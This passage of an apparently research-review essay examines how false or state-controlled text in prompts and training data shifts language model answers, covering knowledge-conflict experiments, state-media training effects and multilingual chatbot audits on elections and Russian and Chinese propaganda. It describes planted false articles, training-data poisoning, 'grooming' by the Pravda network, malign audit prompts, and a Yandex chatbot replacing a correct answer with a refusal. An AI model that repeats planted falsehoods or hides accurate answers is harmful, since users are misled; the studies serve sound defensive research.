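The main models came from T5, a Google family with up to 11 billion weights. They returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time after fine-tuning on questions that people had typed into a search engine, and up to 75% of the time after fine-tuning on questions about news. Many of the other answers matched neither name and were usually wrong, so false text can make a model answer wrongly without making it repeat the false claim. The swaps also made some passages clumsy. Human graders found the expected answer in 82% of the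 swapped passages they checked, compared with 91% of the originals.

Models kept to the original answer more often on questions they had seen in fine-tuning than on new ones, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. Both results fit the idea that a strong prior protects against false text. But the questions were familiar because the researchers had trained the model on them, not because they were about famous people or places.

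Longpre and colleagues regarded answering from memory instead of the passage as a fault, because a system that looks things up should use what it finds. When they added swapped passages to the training data, the models almost stopped doing this. How much a model relies on a text therefore depends on how developers trained it to use texts, as well as on what it has memorized.

### How far a text moves an answer

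Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in a model's probabilities. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that capture them. The persuasion score ψ measures how far one text moves the answer to one question, and the susceptibility score χ is the average of ψ over many texts:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

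χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

- q is a question about a particular entity, c is a text placed before it, and a is a possible answer.
- p(a | q) is the probability of an answer before the model reads the text in question (formally, an average over all the texts).
- p(a | c, q) is the probability of that answer after the model reads the text.
- p(c) is the weight given to each text.

Both scores are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A text that changes nothing scores zero.

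Suppose a model names the governor of Lagos State correctly with a probability of 0.95 and the registrar of Odanla with a probability of 0.30. A false text lowers these to 0.90 and 0.05. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, the persuasion scores are

Governor: 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.02 nats

Registrar: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.70) ≈ 0.20 nats

On this scale, the text moved the answer about the registrar ten times as far, although accuracy fell only five times as much (25 points versus 5).

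Treating all wrong answers as one outcome also hides whether the model gives the particular wrong answer a fraudster wants. Suppose that before the model reads the text, it has a 0.01 chance of naming the registrar the fraudster wants and a 0.69 chance of giving some other wrong name. If the text changes these chances to 0.90 and 0.05, counting the fraudster's choice separately gives a score of about 3.8 nats. Most users would have received a wrong name without the text, but with it nearly all of them receive the one the fraudster wants.

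Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six models from Pythia, an open family that ranges from 70 million to 12 billion weights and whose training text is public. The tests covered 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages. Each topic had 50 real entities, 50 that GPT-4 invented, and 600 short texts, some of which simply stated an answer.

In the 6.9-billion-weight model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics when the questions were open, and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Du and colleagues suspect that on the remaining topics the model had learned little about the real entities either.

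An invented entity is an extreme case of an unfamiliar one. The researchers also measured degrees of familiarity by counting how often each entity appeared near its correct answer in the training text. More familiar entities tended to be less susceptible, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The pattern was clearer among the highest susceptibility scores, which very familiar entities seldom reached. Unfamiliar entities had scores ranging from low to high.

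These results support the prediction in small, old models that had no chatbot training. The scores use only the first token of each answer, and they count movement towards the truth the same as movement away from it. A model that is highly susceptible on Odanla would also benefit most from reading the real government notice.

### The same conflict in ten languages

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, ran a similar test in ten languages. They translated 898 questions about entities and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model first answered from memory, then answered again after reading a text in the same language that contradicted its answer if it had been right or supplied the correct answer if it had been wrong.

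The table shows averages over the six models.

| Language | Correct from memory (%) | Correct answers kept after a false text (%) | Wrong answers corrected by a true text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47 | 13.7 | 81.3 |
| German | 44 | 13.4 | 81.0 |
| French | 43 | 12.8 | 80.5 |
| Afrikaans | 39 | 10.7 | 83.2 |
| Turkish | 36 | 13.2 | 81.5 |
| Swahili | 31 | 11.1 | 77.7 |
| Icelandic | 31 | 14.3 | 79.3 |
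| Chinese | 28 | 16.4 | 83.0 |
| Japanese | 28 | 15.3 | 82.4 |
| Bengali | 21 | 12.4 | 78.5 |

Models were not generally easier to mislead in languages where they knew less. They kept the most correct answers (third column) in Chinese and Japanese, where they knew relatively little (second column), and the fewest in Afrikaans, where they knew more. The differences were small, with less than 6 points between the highest and lowest languages.

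False text reduced the number of correct answers more in English than in Bengali, because the models had more correct answers in English to begin with. Out of 100 questions, the average fell from about 47 to 6 in English and from 21 to 3 in Bengali.

This is evidence against the simple prediction, but the test could easily have missed an effect. The prompt instructed models to answer from the text provided, so they followed the text nearly everywhere, which left little room for languages to differ. The third column also includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in that language. In Bengali, these were probably the facts it recalled most reliably, and so the hardest to override. The questions concerned the same entities in every language, so the table compares weak and strong languages rather than obscure and famous entities.

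On true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, models kept 28.4% of their correct answers on average. The results only partly fit Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of text in a language determines how many correct answers models keep on these questions. The rates in English (30.7%) and Turkish (25.1%) fit, but Icelandic, which has little text, reached 30.5%, and Japanese, which has plenty, reached only 26.0%.

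The researchers also gave models a text in one language and a question in another. They report that, on questions about entities, true texts in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans corrected errors more effectively than texts in Chinese, Japanese or Bengali. They attribute this to the first three languages' use of the Latin alphabet, in which the names originally appeared. False texts might influence answers across languages in the same way, and a shared alphabet could then matter more to an attacker than how much text a language has.

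### State-written news in training data

Unlike false text in a prompt, which affects one conversation, text in the training data can affect every user. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) is the most extensive work on this and combines six studies.

Five of the six concern China, and the last covers 37 other countries. For China, the researchers focus on two kinds of news that they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of President Xi Jinping.

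In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Of its nearly 190 million documents, 1.64% shared long runs of wording with the state-coordinated articles. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Most matches were partial overlaps, often of standard official phrases.

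Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking those sites. The researchers also found 41 times as many matching documents as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site, but only 12 times as many as documents whose wording matched Chinese Wikipedia articles. The second ratio is fairer because it counts copies of both kinds of text.

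Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested their models for traces of the same text. In January 2025, the researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This suggests that the models were probably trained on this text, but it does not show that the text influenced their other answers.

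### What extra training changed

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested that influence directly. They gave Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, extra training on one of three sets of Chinese text: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and from the same years, or ordinary web pages. They then trained every version on the same English instructions and asked, in Chinese, 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a version without the extra Chinese text.

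After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable than the original almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, while the gap between scripted and other state-controlled news suggests that the scripts themselves also had an effect. When the prompt asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democracy, but after training on the same number of ordinary web pages, it was still that China is an autocracy.

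This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text, so it provides the main causal evidence. It shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift is a poor guide to the effect in commercial models. The study added the scripted news late in training, when text tends to have more influence, and in a higher concentration than in commercial training data, where it is mixed with a great deal of other text.

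Llama 2's earlier training had also included very little Chinese. This may be why 6,400 articles had such a large effect on it, which would support the idea that models are easier to steer where their training data is thin. The experiment cannot establish this, because it did not vary the amount of earlier Chinese training while keeping everything else the same. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but the two models differ in many other ways.

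The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the extra text, and weaker in traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with it. It also appeared in English, so such text can affect people who never use Chinese. Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text in training data, suggests that a small number of documents can change some of a model's behaviour.

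### From one small model to commercial chatbots

If state-coordinated media influences commercial models in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages in November 2023. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants compared them. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

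In tests from spring 2024, language models judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each model judged its own answers, but a check against human judgements gave similar results overall. The fifth study used questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models in that study also gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

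Because the researchers changed only the language of each question, these comparisons show that language changes the answer, but not why. Chinese-speaking authors may hold more favourable views of China without any state direction, and developers' later training may work differently in the two languages. The control questions rule out a general tendency to be positive in Chinese, but they do not separate the effect of state media from that of sincere opinion. The scripted-news experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it does not show how much of the difference state media accounts for in a commercial model.

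The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, which makes it easier to link text in that language to one government. In early 2025, the researchers asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

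The less free a country's press, the more answers in its own language favoured the government compared with answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern remained in most checks that replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, but did not appear for questions about the United States and China in the same local languages. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly in the Claude models.

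This evidence is correlational. Countries with controlled media also differ from others in wealth, political culture and how much their citizens write online. The checks make a general bias in certain languages a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out every other difference between the countries.

All these comparisons measure which of two answers is more favourable, not which is true. A favourable Chinese answer can be correct, and an English answer can be unfairly hostile. A rate of 75% also shows only how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. Audits that grade chatbots' answers to specific propaganda claims measure falsehood better.

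Waight and colleagues did test factual answers in a smaller study of childhood vaccines, where official dates determine the right answer. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus when children should receive each dose, using the main languages of 59 countries but without naming the country. Where the local schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. This looks like the same default to American rules that Wang and Suresh found in legal answers.

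Models gave the local schedule more often when most of a language's speakers lived in one country. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate was about 8% for a country with 60% of its language's speakers and 17% for one with 98%. An institution can influence a model by publishing most of the text on a subject, even if, like these health ministries, it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Here, that influence made the answers more accurate for local users.

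### The same tests on 2026 models

The models in the main paper were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the tests and published the results on a companion website. For *Model Audit* (2026), they put 828 questions about six countries, in Chinese and English, to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Newer models have since replaced many of these, but the pattern persisted through at least two years of changes in how companies train models.

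A small difference between a model's answers in two languages does not prove that the model is balanced, because its answers may favour the same side in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time. But when *Cross-Model Audit* (2026) compared models within the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Even its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

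*Cross-National Audit* (2026) found the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers in the newer models. But this replication excluded any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original paper included refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions about the 37 countries, and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. The results for models that refused often may therefore omit many of the most sensitive subjects.

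In *Memorization Evidence* (2026), newer and larger models completed more of the state-media phrases from memory than their predecessors. Some of the increase may come from a difference in the test, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commentary. Still, the results give no sign that developers have removed this material from training.

### Too little text or too few sources

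Chinese text is plentiful, with nearly 190 million documents in CulturaX alone, so a simple shortage cannot explain the slant in Chinese answers. The weakness is that few of the accounts are independent, because one government controls what much of the press may publish about politics.

Scarcity and control can both leave a model with one side of a story. A private fraudster can exploit scarcity with little effort. The property developer's forty articles, for example, are enough to crowd out Odanla's single notice about the registrar. Dominating a language with abundant text takes something like a state's power over publishing. If a million Chinese documents mention a political institution, about 240,000 of them would have to repeat official wording to reach the highest share that Waight and colleagues found.

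The two problems also need different remedies. More text about Odanla would help if it came from people who know the town, but more Chinese news from the same controlled sources would not add independent accounts. Turkmenistan has both problems, because little digital text exists in Turkmen and the country's press is among the least free in the world. Scarcity alone does not seem to produce a slant towards the government. Estonian has far less text than Chinese, but Estonia has a free press, and the countries with the freest press showed no such slant on average.

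Scarcity might still make control more effective. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is underrepresented in training and spoken mostly in one country. Their vaccine study supports the expectation about languages concentrated in one country. The effect of underrepresentation remains a hypothesis, because the 37-country comparison did not separate it from press freedom and excluded languages that the models handled poorly.

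The state-media results also fit only part of the definition of manipulation. Governments script news to influence readers, but the researchers write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026) that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models. The slant in the models' output could be a side effect of propaganda aimed at newspaper readers. Users may still receive it without seeing the newspaper's name, which might have warned them.

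A training experiment could separate the effect of having little text about a subject from the effect of one side controlling much of that text. Researchers could invent several countries and train copies of the same model on either a thousand or a million documents about each one, with one-sided accounts making up either 10% or 50% of the total. If the 50% share shifted answers equally in both collections, the balance of sources would matter regardless of the amount of text. Adding the same forty false articles to each collection would test whether a small-scale attacker succeeds only where text is scarce.

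## Audits of chatbots in several languages

In experiments with planted text, researchers choose what a model reads. A deployed chatbot usually searches the live web, and its developer has trained it to deal with dubious claims. Audits in more than one language can show whether people who don't use English get worse answers, and whether they are more likely to receive falsehoods spread on purpose.

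### Election rules in English and Spanish

Voting rules are an ordinary subject, but a wrong answer about them can do real harm. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested chatbots on this subject for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, they asked six models the same questions about ten US states in English and Spanish. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each state, they asked 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a resident can vote by mail, and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims about its elections. The models could search the web and answered each question once in each language, for a total of 2,400 answers.

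Analysts graded answers to ordinary questions against reference answers compiled from official sources. These answers counted as accurate and complete only if a voter could follow them without problems such as missing a deadline or having a ballot rejected. A language model graded the answers to leading questions, and analysts checked 5% of its grades.

| Type of question | Result | English (%) | Spanish (%) |
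|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accurate and complete | 71 | 55 |
| Ordinary | Right at the core, but incomplete or unclear | 16 | about 27 |
| Ordinary | Outdated or wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Leading | Rejected the false claim | 91 | 89 |
| Leading | Agreed with the false claim | 1 | 2 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 16-point gap came from Spanish answers that were correct but left something out, such as a deadline. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12% in English. On the simple question of whether people can vote by mail, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones.

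This is largely a language effect, because the models could often give the missing details in English. They cited similar kinds of sources in both languages, mainly government websites, so they seem to have found the rules but left more out of their Spanish answers. The size of the drop varied by model. Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, while GPT-5.5's smaller drop, from 89% to 82%, could be due to chance with 150 questions per language.

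Other errors had little to do with language. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 elections to correct a mismatched signature, but five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days. A voter who relied on the old limit could miss the deadline. Pages with the old rule probably still outnumber pages with the new one. A general lack of text cannot be the cause, because American election law is well documented.

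The leading questions are more relevant to manipulation. Models agreed with the false claim in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. That difference could be chance, and the results are hard to reconcile with a true increase of more than about three percentage points. Accuracy fell considerably in Spanish without a matching rise in agreement with false claims, which is evidence against a simple link between lower accuracy and greater susceptibility to manipulation.

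De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for new or very local rumours. The false claims they tested came from prominent controversies in each state, and the models did best on past claims of election fraud, which journalists had often already debunked. They did worse on concerns that are harder to refute, such as non-citizens voting. On a question about "ballot harvesting" (third parties collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to reject the claim in either language. One in six Spanish answers to leading questions cited no source, compared with about 3% in English, so Spanish speakers had less to check the answers against.

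### Broader surveys of news and civic questions

Two larger studies cover more countries but reveal less about language. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Refusals were not graded, but this made almost no difference because the assistants refused only 17 of all 3,113 questions, including extra local ones.

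In the EBU's study, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 groups, each made up of the answers that one broadcaster evaluated in one language. Each group had about 120 answers, so chance cannot explain a range this wide. Differences between graders might explain it, because each broadcaster's own journalists judged its answers. The questions also asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, so a website that is hard to search could lead to more answers with problems. The EBU states that it did not design the study to compare languages.

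Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one direct link to a source, a difference that did not depend on the graders' judgement. Georgia's public broadcaster also reported that the assistants seldom relied on its site consistently and mostly used English-language summaries instead. This may do little harm when the question is about American tariffs, but the assistants could miss an event that only Georgian media covered.

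*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) reports how experts scored eight free chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries during 2025. The overall score, out of 5, averages marks for factual accuracy, neutrality, balance and tone. Overall scores were above 4.10 in Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and 3.88 or lower in Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico.

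The researchers questioned the chatbots in English and local languages but combined the scores for each topic, which hides any effect of language. Spain outscored Mexico, but the choice of topics is a more likely reason than language, since both countries use Spanish. Spain's topics were hate crimes and political corruption, while Mexico's were judicial reform and sexual diversity. Egypt tied with Brazil for the highest factual accuracy, at 4.38. Dragomir and colleagues attribute the detailed answers about LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt to decades of reporting by human-rights groups and foreign media. Outsiders can thus fill gaps left by a country's own media, at least on subjects that interest them. Each country had only two topics, so choosing different ones could easily change the ranking.

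### Pro-China claims in English and Mandarin

To test how chatbots handle deliberate falsehoods across languages, researchers need to ask about the same false claims in each one. Lin and Blachez (2026) did this in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, a study for NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells data on false claims to AI developers. They tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. For each claim, they used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt written to elicit misinformation.

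The audit used 660 prompts, but its main results exclude the malign ones and cover 220 answers in each language. Chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of the Mandarin answers (about 73) and 24% of the English ones (about 53). One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot rejected this claim in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

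Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the state's influence over Mandarin-language media. Their other findings fit this explanation. Chatbots used stock phrases of Chinese propaganda in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones. They also cited the Chinese edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in Mandarin, but never cited Sputnik in English. The pattern matches the slant that Waight and colleagues found in models' Chinese answers. Language was not the only factor, however, since the rates also varied by subject.

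| Subject of the false claim | Repeated in English (%) | Repeated in Mandarin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the West | 15 | 25 |
| Taiwan | 33 | 38 |

Changing the subject from the West to Taiwan raised the rate of false answers by 18 percentage points in English and 13 in Mandarin. Changing the language from English to Mandarin raised it by 10 points for questions about the West and 5 for questions about Taiwan. Questions about Taiwan in English were therefore more likely to get a false answer than questions about the West in Mandarin.

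Lin and Blachez suggest that international media seldom report local news from Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media to dominate the sources. That would explain why English offered less protection on Taiwan than on the West. However, Taiwan's free press publishes reliable reporting on the island's politics in Mandarin. Perhaps the chatbots failed to find it, or Taiwanese journalists saw no reason to deny a petition that few of their readers had heard of.

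The results for individual chatbots are much less reliable, because each gave only 20 of these answers per language. Meta AI's rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin represent two answers and five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The audit's list of models includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were well over a year old at the time, so the average may overstate the error rate of the best current chatbots.

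The company behind the chatbot may matter as much as the language. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the audit, had the highest error rate, at 30% in English and 50% in Mandarin. When NewsGuard later tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten pro-China claims, the chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

### When a refusal counts as a failure

"Failed to debunk" and "repeated a false claim" are different measures, because a chatbot that declines to answer fails to debunk the claim without misleading anyone. An earlier NewsGuard audit (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*) tested ten chatbots in seven languages in January 2025 and reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting both false claims and non-answers as failures. It also reported more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than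 in English, but the headline rates alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap in failure rates came from false claims.

The choice of measure can reverse a trend. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of responses with false claims in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while non-answers fell from 31% to zero. If both count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. But a user in 2025 was almost twice as likely to receive a falsehood. Even among prompts that received an answer, the share with false claims rose from 26% to 35%. The change coincided with chatbots gaining access to the live web. The seven-language results date from January 2025, in the middle of this change, and are mainly of historical interest.

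For *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Ihor Samokhodskyi (2026), founder of the research project Policy Genome, asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha, a town where Russian forces killed civilians in 2022. He reported refusals separately.

Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. If refusals counted as failures, Alice would score the same in both languages, even though only Russian speakers would be told falsehoods. Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing a correct answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal, which a lack of information cannot explain.

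The percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on few answers; 86% of seven answers, for example, is six. DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin narratives in two of its seven Russian answers (29%) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. That difference could easily be chance, although one answer called the invasion a "special military operation", the Kremlin's own term. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were accurate on 86% to 95% of the questions and never endorsed propaganda outright, but they sometimes presented established facts as matters of opinion.

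Russian has far more digital text than Ukrainian, yet the Kremlin's wording appeared in DeepSeek's Russian answers. This small result suggests that control of a language's media matters more here than a shortage of text, but it can't establish the cause. Samokhodskyi states in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the research does not aim to prove intent or infer causality, but his opinion article *I tested Russia's AI* calls Alice's answers an "information weapon". Alice's deleted answer supports a charge of censorship, but no similar evidence shows that DeepSeek's developers intended its Russian answers.

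### Grooming or data voids

The best-known suspected case of grooming is the Pravda network, a group of websites that copies material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels into many languages. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and describes several hundred sites, including some in African countries and in minority languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to an estimate in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

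In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots were repeating the network's claims and concluded that the network was grooming the chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, using a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt for each claim, which produced 450 responses. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm linked to AI, reproduces this method. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of responses, debunked it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24% on the network's claims, counting non-answers as failures. On the same basis, the March rate was 52%, so the rate roughly halved in two months if the questions were equally hard.

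*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputed the conclusion. It put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025, repeating each question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but four of them used the link to support a falsehood.

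The 34% and 5% figures measure different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts deliberately tried to elicit misinformation, and NewsGuard tested more chatbots on more claims than Alyukov and colleagues did. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some answers as failures even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. They graded answers only on whether they supported the false claim, so a refusal counted as a success.

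Their case for data voids rests on which questions produced the links.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from the NewsGuard audit | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce links to Pravda sites on every kind of question. Because the links appeared only on narrow questions, the researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda sites when better sources were lacking. They add that the network copies material indiscriminately, whereas someone who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

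The results count against the idea that the network had broadly corrupted these chatbots. The data-void explanation is plausible but less well supported. The researchers inferred the voids from the type of question and did not measure how many reliable pages each topic had. The narrow questions also closely followed the wording of Pravda stories, so a search engine might have ranked those stories highly even if good sources existed. Links mainly show what a chatbot retrieved, so they are weak evidence about any effect of false text in training data.

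Grooming and data voids can both explain the same result, because a publisher can fill a void on purpose. The publisher's intent matters for deciding whether Russia is targeting AI systems, but it matters less to the user, who reads the same false story either way. Alyukov and colleagues propose more reliable reporting on neglected topics, which would help in both cases.

A later study fits the pattern of weakness on obscure claims. Researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from articles by a fake human-rights group founded by the leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of the answers treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them, while 52% rejected them. Most of the rest discussed the topic without mentioning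 that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that the study used one of its retired models, which was never available in ChatGPT.

### Russian sources across languages

Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots only in English, reasoning that it is the network's main language. But a data void can exist in one language and not in another. In a 2025 test by Nordic fact-checkers, Copilot confirmed in Danish a false story that a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Defence24's *Have Russian disinformation methods in the Nordic region changed?* reports that Copilot's only source was the Danish edition of Pravda. ChatGPT answered more cautiously, pointing to conflicting reports.

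A single answer does not show that Danish speakers face a higher risk than English speakers, and a wider comparison found little effect of language. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) of ISD put questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The questions covered five topics in three styles and produced 300 answers. About 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state. The count varied little by language, from 9 of 60 answers in French and German to 12 of 60 in Spanish and Italian.

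Wording and topic made more difference. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. They appeared in almost a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment and were least common in answers about refugees. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

The chatbots often cited sources in other languages, which may explain why language had a small effect. Most of the Russian sources in Spanish and Italian answers were in English. ChatGPT cited one English article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani website, in its Italian, Spanish and German answers. But with 60 answers per language, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points. It also counted citations whether the answer endorsed or criticised the source, so it measures exposure to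 state media more than acceptance of false claims.

The network could also reach models' training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions. The Russian and Ukrainian editions had 79% of them, and the other 42 had 405. The links are therefore most common in the two languages whose speakers write most about the war, and do not simply increase where coverage is scarcer. Even a few links could matter, though, in a small edition with few editors to remove them.

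### Chatbots compared with search engines

People may use a search engine instead of a chatbot, but it searches the same web with the same data voids. In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare chatbots and search engines for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The two organisations wrote one neutral and one leading question about each story, all in English, and tested six chatbots and four search engines.

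The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The test was generous to the search engines, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and a user might have clicked on a false link even on a page that passed. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most.

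Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Both points are fair. The test measures how chatbots handle false stories a user has already heard, not how often they introduce such stories to people asking about something else.

NPR's experiment does not show whether chatbots keep their advantage in other languages. They might even extend it, because they can search in several languages at once. Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy researcher, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found that source and summarised it for him. A chatbot that reliably did this could fill a data void in one language with sources from another. But searching more languages helps only if one of them has a reliable source, and Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found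 that AI tools are wrong more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

### Language, topic and chance

Three of the audits allow a rough comparison between the effect of a question's language and the effect of its topic or wording.

| Audit | Outcome | Largest gap between languages (points) | Another gap in the same audit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Accurate and complete answers on voting | 16 | About 18, between Pennsylvania and Ohio |
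| Lin and Blachez | Pro-China false claims repeated | 9 | 15, between Taiwan and the West |
| Maristany de las Casas | Russian state sources cited | 5 | 13, between neutral and malicious wording |

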